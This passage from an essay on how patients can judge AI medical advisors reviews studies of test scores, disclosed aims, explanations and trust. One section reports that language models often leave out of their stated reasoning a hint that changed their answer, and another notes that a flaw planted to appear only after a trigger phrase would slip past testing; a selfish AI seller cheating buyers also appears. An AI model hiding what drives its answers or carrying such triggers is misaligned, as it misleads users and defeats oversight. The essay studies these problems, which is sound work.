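Someone who chose at random among the high scorers would have picked a bad system 12.5%, 33% and 75% of the time in the three markets. Participants did better than this when bad systems were rare, about as well when six in ten were bad, and worse in the worst market. Seeing the scores led to about 1.2 more correct answers per ten questions in the best market and 0.8 more in the middle one. In the worst market, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. So laypeople can use a simple, honest score well, at least where most high scorers deserve their scores.

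The scores did not help people decide whether to use an AI system at all. In the worst market, participants delegated about a third of their questions, and seeing the scores did not significantly change that. Yet the high-scoring systems there were right only 34% of the time on average, so anyone who delegated would have done better by tossing a coin. Participants overestimated the share of bad systems when few were bad and underestimated it when most were, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected them. The patient is no better placed to know how many high-scoring medical advisors fail in ordinary use.

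Even people who knew exactly which system was good delegated only 57.7% of their questions to the AI systems, and they earned about 20% less than if they had always used the good one. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident or may have wanted to stay in control. The loss is large, though the estimate is rough because the group had only 30 people. The patient might likewise prefer her own guess even if she learned through disclosure that Advisor B is excellent.

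The scores in this experiment were also much easier to use than anything Advisor B's developer is likely to publish. Each was a single number, on the same scale for all ten systems, and the researchers made sure no bad results were hidden. To give patients something similar, someone would have to choose the test, run it on every advisor and publish all the results, which is most of a certifier's work.

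### Publishing an advisor's aims

Test scores measure what an advisor can do, but a capable advisor may serve someone else's interests. If Advisor A's maker earned money whenever users bought a certain brand of painkiller, the patient would want to know, and she would not need technical knowledge to see why it mattered.

Erlei tested this kind of disclosure with the market game described earlier, in which buyers have a big or a small problem and only sellers can tell which. Each game lasted one round, so sellers had no reputation to protect. Sellers could let a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set their prices and choose treatments. Some could also choose its aim, such as maximising the seller's earnings or the combined earnings of seller and buyer. Some buyers saw this aim, while others saw only that the seller was using an AI.

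With no rules to stop sellers cheating, 53% of buyers went to a selfish AI when its aim was hidden, probably because it set lower prices. Only 11% did when they could see its aim. The share who chose an AI that maximised combined earnings was 20% when aims were hidden and 58% when they were visible. When aims were visible, more buyers entered the market (80% compared with 66%), and buyers and sellers together made 74% of what they could have earned, compared with 52%.

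In another version, every AI had the selfish aim. Disclosing this reduced the share of buyers who approached a seller from 70% to 56%. Many of those who stayed away were wise to, because the selfish AI always gave the cheap treatment, which does nothing for a big problem, and charged for the expensive one. Disclosure can therefore protect people even when it makes a market look less healthy.

Erlei compared disclosing freely chosen aims with a liability rule, under which sellers had to solve the buyer's problem. Liability raised the market's efficiency by about 35 percentage points, and disclosure raised it by about 20. Liability also removed people's reluctance to deal with an AI. Without any rule, 66% of buyers approached a human seller and between 44% and 50% approached a selfish AI seller, depending on the data the model had seen. With liability, 77% or 78% of buyers approached the seller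 in every case.

Liability would suit the patient because she would not have to read or understand anything. But the liability rule in the game made it impossible for sellers to leave a problem unsolved. A real liability rule works through courts and insurers, and the patient would have to discover that the advice had harmed her and then prove it.

The disclosed aims in the experiment were true because the researchers wrote the instructions and ran the model themselves. A real company could publish an admirable aim and train its advisor for something else. Even when a company gives its model the aim it publishes, the model may not follow it. In simulations where buyers could see which treatment they were getting, a model told to care only about fairness still gave the cheap treatment to half the buyers with a big problem. If the patient ran Advisor B on her own computer, she could read its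 instructions but could not see any aims it had picked up in training.

Companies also have a reason not to disclose their AI's aims. In the game without rules, sellers earned most when their AI was selfish and buyers didn't know it. Disclosure would therefore probably have to be compulsory, and somebody would have to check that it was accurate.

### Admitting weaknesses

A developer could also tell people where its advisor tends to go wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in Britain who were not chosen for medical knowledge. Each saw an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that most influenced the AI.

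Participants first read one of five introductions. The most basic had no example assessments, while the most detailed had two, one confident and one unconfident, and warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's assessment.

People who read the warning trusted the AI's assessments about 6 points more on a 100-point scale than people who read only the most basic introduction, and they also thought the AI was more accurate. A third group saw the same kind of examples without the warning. Its ratings fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the examples may have raised trust and the warning may have done very little. Whatever the cause, telling people about a serious weakness did not make them noticeably warier.

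It is hard to say whether the extra trust was deserved. In every group, people's average trust was close to the share of the assessments they saw that were correct, but Ventura and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence. Trust also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

They conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read. The set of cases accounted for about 6% of the variation in trust, and about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from the AI's real performance. The 31% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so the gap between trust and performance would have varied from set to set even if everybody had rated every assessment 70. Participants only rated the assessments and never had to act on one, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have changed what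 they did.

The warning also gave them little to act on. Someone who learns that blurry photographs confuse an AI can take a sharper one, but these participants could not, because the researchers had chosen the photographs. The line suggested earlier, "not tested for people with kidney disease", at least gives a patient a reason to call the pharmacist.

### Showing how an answer came about

Defenders of openness often expect that users who can see how a system reaches its answer will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula, which added up an amount for each feature,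 such as floor area or the number of bathrooms. The formula used either two features or eight.

People who saw the two-feature formula understood it, since they were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no better at following the model when they should have, even though it was more accurate than they were. They were also worse at spotting its big mistakes. The model priced two unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high, and people who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who could not.

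Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had drawn people's attention away from the apartment. In a later experiment they added a note that these apartments were unusual, and the difference nearly disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment where they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's.

The patient could make the same mistake. She might read a clear account of how both tablets depend on one liver enzyme and fail to notice that the advisor never asked about her kidneys. Even without knowing any pharmacology, she can protect herself a little by listing anything unusual about her case before she asks, such as other illnesses, high doses and herbal remedies, and then checking whether the answer deals with each item. If it ignores her kidneys, she has reason to ask again, though an answer that mentions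 them may still be wrong.

Doctors might do better with explanations than laypeople, because they can judge whether the reasons make sense. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked them to judge the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw AI predictions, some of them from a deliberately biased model, and about half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of what the AI had based its predictions on.

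| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% |
|---|---|
| Normal AI, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI, with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations may have helped a little against the biased AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even the largest gain in that range would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI. The explanations also revealed the bias by highlighting plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

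Explanations also added little when the AI worked well. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last gain was not significant. Both studies used maps drawn over images, and a written argument might help more. But if specialists gain so little from maps of scans they are trained to read, patients seem unlikely to catch errors by reading about enzymes.

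Readers can also miss errors in written arguments. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a language model's answers to simple factual questions, with the reasoning behind each. The researchers planted an error in the reasoning in half of the cases. In one, the model stated that Miami is in California, then correctly answered that it is not on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, so they noticed errors to some extent.

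The model's tone affected participants slightly more. The researchers sometimes ended the reasoning with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning" or with an expression of doubt. People accepted 96% of answers after the first and 84% after the second, though neither indicated whether the answer was right. Most participants could probably have answered the Miami question themselves. A patient who knows nothing about her tablets has less basis for doubting an answer given in a confident tone.

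### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

All of this assumes that an advisor's stated reasons are the reasons for its answer. Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the answer may depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning shows what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint has influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

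*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models disclosed a hint's influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's opinion, the rate was only 53.9%.

This last result matters for the patient. Suppose she types that her sister takes both tablets and feels fine. The remark might lead the advisor to answer "safe", and there would then be a roughly even chance that it would explain its answer entirely in terms of enzymes. She would never know that her remark had decided the answer. She would do better to ask the question without mentioning what she hopes to hear.

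Where a layperson reads the reasoning may matter even more. Many products show users only the final answer, with a short justification, and hide or summarise the longer text that the model wrote first. When Young searched for words that acknowledged the hint, they appeared in about 87.5% of the longer texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword search is a crude measure, and in earlier work Young found that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. But a gap of nearly 60 points is too large for the method alone to explain. An advisor's short justification seems to be a worse place to look for what influenced it than the longer text.

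Even complete reasoning is hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured which steps in a model's written reasoning mattered. They took solutions to maths problems, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step mattered if that proportion changed sharply after it.

Two steps in one of the model's solutions looked almost the same, each raising the possibility of a mistake. One had no effect on the outcome, while the other uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. A reader could not have told from the words which step mattered.

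Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of what was achievable. A model trained specifically for the task did fairly well on solutions with wrong final answers but poorly on those with correct ones. Much of the reasoning was also unnecessary, since in 61% of one model's attempts, the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards.

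The models were small and solved maths problems, and the judges were AI systems rather than people. A patient reading about her tablets has an easier text than the judges had, but much less skill. The results are a reason for her to treat an advisor's reasons as a second piece of advice from the same source, which she can compare with the facts she gave it. Some researchers argue that the reasoning, though incomplete, can still alert a trained monitor to bad behaviour, so specialists could use it on her behalf.

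### When other people inspect

The patient gains most from openness if competent outsiders inspect Advisor B for her. Open-source software has existed for decades, and two well-known incidents show how such inspection works in practice.

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a flaw later named Heartbleed. A computer connected to a server could request that it repeat a short message while claiming that the message was much longer. The server did not check the length, and sent back the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Anybody could read the faulty code, but the flaw remained for two years, until a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently in spring 2014. By then it affected roughly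 one in six of the web's secure servers.

Companies with billions of dollars relied on OpenSSL, and presumably many of them assumed that others had checked it. When the Heartbleed bug was discovered, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The earlier calculation was encouraging when it assumed ten independent examiners, but Heartbleed shows that software can have far fewer examiners than users. A million people using Advisor B would be no evidence that anyone had tested its advice on drug interactions.

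The other incident went better, though partly by luck. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained xz, then hidden a back door in it that would have let an intruder take control of affected machines. Freund published his findings about five weeks after the first compromised release, before it had reached most ordinary users.

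Freund could investigate xz without working on the project or asking permission. With a closed product, he could have noticed the delay but would have had to ask the company about the cause. Openness helped, but only after a side effect had made him suspicious. Reading the project's public code would not have revealed the whole attack, because an essential part appeared only in the packaged files that people installed. A website that offers Advisor B could likewise run something other than the published weights.

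AI models are harder to inspect than either of these programs. Once engineers knew where to look for Heartbleed, they could point to a missing check and fix it. An AI advisor's error about a drug is not contained in one readable line, so examiners mostly have to find it by asking the advisor questions. Almost any test that left out a particular phrase would miss a flaw planted to appear only after that phrase, and the flaw need not slow the model down.

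Outsiders test closed AI models as well as open ones. In the Oxford experiment on medical scenarios, researchers tested the closed GPT-4o in the same way as two models with public weights. The study of real health conversations in four countries was about ChatGPT, which is also closed. Researchers tend to examine what many people use, so a famous closed advisor may get more scrutiny than an obscure open one.

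Openness matters more when examiners want to know why a model behaves as it does, or to repeat a test later. Du and colleagues had to restart their models from thousands of points partway through a solution, which ordinary customers of a closed chat product usually can't do. Young could go back to DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, to compare it with the earlier result. When a company withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer check the answers it gave people.

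Neither of these studies tested advice about tablets. A test of one product in one use is less likely to be published, and someone has to pay for it. After Heartbleed, several large technology companies agreed to fund the neglected open software they all depended on. Hospitals could jointly fund tests of the advisors their patients use, at little cost to each.

The findings also have to reach the patient. Heartbleed had a memorable name and a logo, newspapers around the world covered it within days, and many websites told their users to change their passwords. But an open model may run inside dozens of apps with different brand names. If a hospital pharmacist published a finding that Advisor B misses a dangerous drug interaction, a patient using one of those apps might not know the warning applied to her advisor unless the app named its model and version.

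## What people learn from using an advisor

The patient may never hear an examiner's warning, but she may have used one of the advisors for months and formed her own opinion of it. People judge hairdressers and satnavs from experience and seldom ask for certificates. If experience could show her how often an advisor is wrong about drugs, she would need neither Advisor A's label nor other people's tests of Advisor B.

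### Trust and performance

Long before chatbots, researchers studied how people learn to trust machines in aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004) reviewed this work in *Trust in Automation* and concluded that trust guides people's reliance on a system when it is too complex for them to understand fully, as both advisors are for the patient.

Lee and See take the terms misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). In one case of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

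A user's trust should match what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. It should also have good resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and it should be specific to a function. Suppose the patient has used Advisor A for a year to plan meals and write letters, and it has done both well. She has good reason to trust it with the next letter, but very little evidence about its advice on drug interactions.

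Using an advisor also teaches people more about some of its errors than others. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is when they decide how readily a system should warn. Suppose 1% of the drug pairs that people ask about are dangerous, and an advisor warns about 95% of the dangerous pairs and 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 questions it gives 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Users who check each warning with a pharmacist will learn that about 84% of them are false. This feedback is accurate, but it may lead them to ignore the warnings. They have no reason to ask about pairs the advisor called safe, so they don't hear about the five dangerous pairs it missed.

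### Expectations and the first mistake

How people react to an advisor's mistakes depends partly on what they expected. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students judge whether slides of military terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. An honest account of an advisor's weaknesses may therefore reassure people too much, as the warning about the skin lesion AI perhaps did.

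Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people forgive machines less readily than they forgive people. They imagine a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Few people would stop trusting their own judgement after that, but many would lose confidence in a satnav that made the same mistake.

In the first of five experiments, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts with the results, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine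 their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments, which had 2,367 participants in total. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. Those who had expected the model to be nearly perfect were right to think less of it after seeing its errors, but that was no reason to prefer a worse forecaster. Participants who had also seen the human's errors had evidence that the human was less accurate. On average, people who knew nothing about the model's record made better choices than people who had seen it.

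*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, reports that people underuse good AI systems but also rely too much on deficient ones, so the underuse is not a general dislike of machines. Part of the reason may be that some mistakes are easier to notice. In other recent experiments, blatant mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally bad ones that were harder to spot, and people reacted to a human adviser's mistakes in much the same way. A patient might stop trusting an advisor that once confuses two famous drugs, but keep trusting one that is often wrong about obscure interactions.

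A certificate can raise expectations too, but in the experiment on bacterial infestations its effect on trust disappeared once people had used the system.

### How people notice a wrong answer

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an answer looks wrong. Its 218 German-speaking participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's estimate of how well the applicant suited the job, then gave their own rating from 0 to 100. Three of the estimates matched the average judgement of a small group of psychology graduate students, and the other three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much qualifications such as work experience and final grade had raised or lowered each estimate.

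Participants noticed the errors. Their own ratings differed from the accurate estimates by about 15 points on average, and from the wrong ones by about 27. They also said the wrong estimates were further from what they had expected, and this "expectation violation" statistically accounted for the whole drop in trust. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because the researchers measured surprise but did not vary it experimentally. Participants also reported their surprise and trust at the same time, so either answer may have influenced the other.

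Trust fell only modestly despite such large errors, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.97 for the accurate estimates and 2.53 for the wrong ones. Participants rated the algorithm's accuracy at 2.72 after three accurate estimates and 2.51 after three wrong ones.

People who saw the bar charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but they stayed closer to its wrong estimates than people who had no chart. The charts for the wrong estimates contained obvious errors. In one, a final grade counted strongly against an applicant even though the CV showed that the grade was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people found the mere presence of an explanation convincing.

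The participants could be surprised because they had the CV and could form their own view of the applicant. The patient has only two drug names, which don't give her enough to do the same. If she does expect a particular answer, it is probably the one she hopes for. Correct advice not to take the new tablet tonight may then surprise her more than wrong advice that she can.

### Which mistakes people remember

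Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing of an AI's mistake affects people's trust in it. Each of 364 people saw 14 images with an AI's classification of each. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm, so everyone who saw a mistake saw the AI classify the other 13 images correctly. The mistake was minor or serious, and it came first, last or at a random point.

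Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when the last classification was a serious mistake and 3.35 when it was a minor one. Some people who saw the mistake at the start regained their confidence after seeing correct answers, though serious mistakes in the military setting were harder to forgive. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

People are right to mind serious mistakes more, because they do more harm. The timing of a single mistake is much less informative, unless the system is getting worse. The evidence that a serious mistake damages trust more when it comes last is fairly weak. The significant differences between individual groups were all in the military setting, where each group had only about 23 people. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer statistically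 significant, although each still mattered separately. If the finding holds, the patient's trust will depend too much on the latest answer she knows to be wrong, and a company could exploit this by arranging for sessions to end well.

Experience may also mislead people about rare disasters. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people. In the first, participants with experience of the task tended to recommend the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. Suppose one advisor gives the patient a slightly clearer answer on 99 questions out of 100, but on the other misses an interaction that puts her in hospital. She will choose that advisor if she goes by which one usually gave the better answer.

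### Errors that nobody discovers

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the true result after every practice forecast, and Freel and colleagues' participants could look at the image themselves. The patient usually has neither advantage. Many laboratory tasks don't make learning easy either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies in which people working with AI advice had, on average, done no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the studies had overlooked design features relevant to how people learn. Even feedback doesn't guarantee learning, though. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 30 rounds of it barely corrected people's estimates of how many systems were bad.

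When people cannot check an AI's answers, they may go by what others tell them about it. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 400 people to decide whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated, which most people cannot do reliably. Each participant had help from two supposed AI systems. According to the instructions, one wrongly flagged 3% of real faces as fake and the other 30%. There was no AI, and the scripted answers flagged half of the real faces in both cases. Participants still relied on the stated rates, and were more likely to believe a system that called a face real if they had read that it often mistook real faces for fakes. This would have been sensible if the rates were true, but participants apparently did not notice that they were false, even after seeing 32 faces with each system.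 An error rate on Advisor A's label could influence the patient in the same way, whether or not it was accurate.

Medical answers are also hard for laypeople to check. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions from the public that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate. They then ran three experiments with 100 laypeople each.

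In one experiment, people tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In another, people who didn't know who had written the answers rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate AI answers as about the same as the doctors'. They also reported being quite willing to follow the less accurate advice, some of which could have harmed them.

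The answers offered few clues. The three kinds did not differ significantly in length, tone or reading difficulty, and people found the AI's answers slightly easier to understand. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that it would not, and that the usual treatment is to drain the air from around the collapsed lung. The model's answer was that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. To someone who knows no medicine, this answer probably sounds more careful than the doctor's.

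These results have limits. An answer counted as less accurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' replies were short forum posts, a few of them careless, and a doctor in a consulting room would do better. The participants also rated the answers without having to act on them. The language model is old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on medical questions, though the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to spot.

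*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports a more recent experiment that recorded people's own diagnoses. Explanations from a language model improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. On those figures, the explained advice would help laypeople overall only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time (21/34). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

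A layperson could read a hundred of an advisor's medical answers and learn mainly that it writes clearly. Research on automation predicts that her trust would follow what she observed, but she would have observed very little about the advisor's accuracy.

### Spot checks

She can learn more by asking questions whose answers she already knows or can look up. The leaflet in a medicine's box lists drugs that people should not combine with it, and public health websites often do too. Before she needs either advisor, she can ask both about some of these pairs. She doesn't need Advisor B's weights, Advisor A's test results or any knowledge of pharmacology, because she only has to check whether their answers agree with the leaflet.

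She should ask about plenty of dangerous pairs, because an advisor that calls everything safe will get a perfect score if she asks only about safe ones. She should use her own words and sometimes leave out a fact such as her kidney disease, to see whether the advisor asks. She can also put the same question differently in a new conversation. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though both may be wrong even if they agree. When she cannot check an answer herself, she can write it down and show it to her pharmacist on her next visit. She should show him the reassurances as well as the warnings, because otherwise she will learn about false alarms but not about missed dangers.

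Suppose she asks ten questions and the advisor gets all of them right. If its true error rate on questions like these is *e*, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of this is

(1 − *e*)¹⁰.

| True error rate | Chance of ten correct answers out of ten | Chance of 50 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.1% |

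An advisor that is wrong about one question in ten would still get every answer right in a ten-question test about a third of the time. By the usual statistical standard, which rejects an error rate only if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, a perfect score can't rule out rates up to about 26%. To rule out rates above 2%, a user would need 149 correct answers in a row. Few people would ask that many questions, and those who did would still have tested only the kinds of question they thought of.

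Ten questions are still a good way to expose a terrible advisor. An advisor that is wrong 2% of the time is 29 times as likely to answer all ten correctly as one that is wrong 30% of the time. In that case, ten correct answers are much stronger evidence than the certificate in the earlier calculation, which had a likelihood ratio of 3.6. But if bad advisors are wrong only 10% of the time, a good one is 2.3 times as likely as a bad one to answer all ten correctly. Ten correct answers would then raise the patient's confidence in Advisor B from 35% to about 56%, well short of their 78% confidence in Advisor A after seeing its certificate.

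One wrong answer in ten is also weaker evidence than it may feel. An advisor that is wrong 10% of the time is about 2.3 times as likely to produce this result as one that is wrong 2% of the time, so it should lower her confidence about as much as a perfect result would have raised it. But the kind of mistake matters. If the advisor calls a pair of drugs safe when the leaflet warns against combining them, she should stop using that advisor for drug questions, because a good one would very rarely miss a danger that well documented.

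The questions she can look up are mostly easy for the same reason. Language models learn from text that probably includes many such leaflets, so an advisor may do better on these pairs than on an unusual combination. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of how well the advisor will answer her own question than the table suggests.

She can correct for this a little by choosing questions that resemble her own case. The advisor described earlier was right 97% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for people with severe kidney disease. It would have about a 74% chance of answering ten ordinary questions correctly, but only about a 0.6% chance if all ten concerned people with severe kidney disease. A patient with that condition would learn far more from the second set of questions, which she could take from the kidney disease sections of several leaflets.

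With Advisor A, she would have to start again whenever the company replaced the model. If she runs Advisor B on her own computer, she can add to her ten answers for as long as she uses it, although its knowledge of new drugs will go out of date.

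## What second opinions add

The patient can ask both advisors about her tablets, or ask one tonight and the pharmacist in the morning, without first deciding which advisor is better. Patients have long taken diagnoses to a second doctor in much the same way, and researchers have measured how often the two doctors disagree.

### Who asks, and what changes

Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second doctor on their own initiative (*Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, 2021). These patients were more often women, middle-aged, well educated, well off and living in cities. Most wanted to check the first doctor's diagnosis or treatment, or to get more information or reassurance. Some hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment, including 59% at one neurology clinic. In a study of eye patients, 41% came because the first doctor had told them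 that nothing could be done or that their outlook was poor.

In one large American programme, 6,791 second opinions across all specialties changed the diagnosis in about 15% of cases and the treatment in about 37% (Jahanzeb, 2026, *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*). Rates elsewhere vary widely. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* found some discrepancy for 45% of 470 patients who had not yet had treatment, and a major one for 29%. In a German programme, second doctors confirmed only about a third of the first treatment recommendations (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020, *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*). Across the 12 studies in *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, agreement on whether the patient needed surgery ranged from 0% to 83%.

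Greenfield and colleagues report in their abstract that discrepancies could have had a major impact in up to 58% of cases. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of discrepancies, not of all patients. It comes from a lung cancer study in which 53 of 91 discrepancies were potentially major. As a share of all 188 patients in the study, the figure is 28%, which is the one Jahanzeb gives.

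None of these rates measures how often an ordinary diagnosis would change, because people seek second opinions when something seems wrong. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) has the same limitation, because it followed 286 patients whose cases had puzzled the primary care staff who referred them to one academic medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in 36 cases, refined it in 188 and was distinctly different in 62, or about one in five.

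A patient's unease may be a poorer guide than a clinician's to whether a second reading will change the diagnosis. Jahanzeb cites a study of 684 men with prostate cancer in which second readings changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases when the urologist requested them and in 25% when the patient did. The breast cancer study found no such difference.

### Which opinion was right

A second opinion that changes a diagnosis may not correct it. Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher who has co-authored studies of second opinions, told Michigan Public (2015) that nobody knew whether the first or the second diagnosis was the real one, adding, "Or maybe both are wrong." Greenfield and colleagues (2021) found that studies seldom followed patients to see how they fared, and that none had a comparison group, looked for unintended harm or measured cost-effectiveness.

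Most patients are pleased with a second opinion. In one Israeli survey, 91% preferred it to the first. But patients who cannot judge a doctor's advice cannot tell which of two opinions is better, so their preference mostly shows that the second doctor listened better or explained more. In a study of neurology patients, the gain in satisfaction had disappeared within two years.

Clinical guidelines offer one outside standard for judging medical opinions. In *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions*, Schulmeyer, Beckmann and colleagues (2023) studied 584 cancer patients and found that only 54.5% of first opinions were complete and followed the guidelines. Without a second opinion, at least one patient in five would have had no complete guideline-based recommendation. This is better evidence of the value of second opinions than disagreement alone,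 though the right treatment for a particular patient sometimes departs from the guideline.

A German network for testicular cancer also tracked survival. Urologists submitted their treatment plans online and received an expert's opinion within 48 hours. *German second-opinion network for testicular cancer* reports that the two opinions differed in 39.5% of 926 cases, and that about one second opinion in six led to a relevant change in treatment. After two years, 90.4% of the patients were alive without their cancer having progressed. That figure covers everyone in the network, so it cannot show how the patients whose treatment changed would have done under the first plan.

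Second doctors are also less independent than patients may assume. Jahanzeb cites interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, some of whom avoided mentioning small disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. Two doctors with the same training may also lean the same way, which makes their agreement less informative than it may seem. In a survey of men with prostate cancer and their urologists, the share of recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, even though some of the men had low-risk disease.

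### How people combine advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, coined the term "egocentric discounting" for people's habit of underweighting other people's opinions relative to their own. In a typical experiment on this habit, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate, and then revise their own. *Seeking advice* calls this underweighting the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. Averaging the estimates usually works best, but people often don't combine them at all.

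More advice does not cure the habit. Yaniv (2012) reports that participants gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. Suppose the patient believes she should leave two hours between her tablets, and gives her own view 70% of the weight. If two advisors both say six hours, she will settle on

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 hours.

If eight advisors say six, she will still settle on about 3.2. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's.

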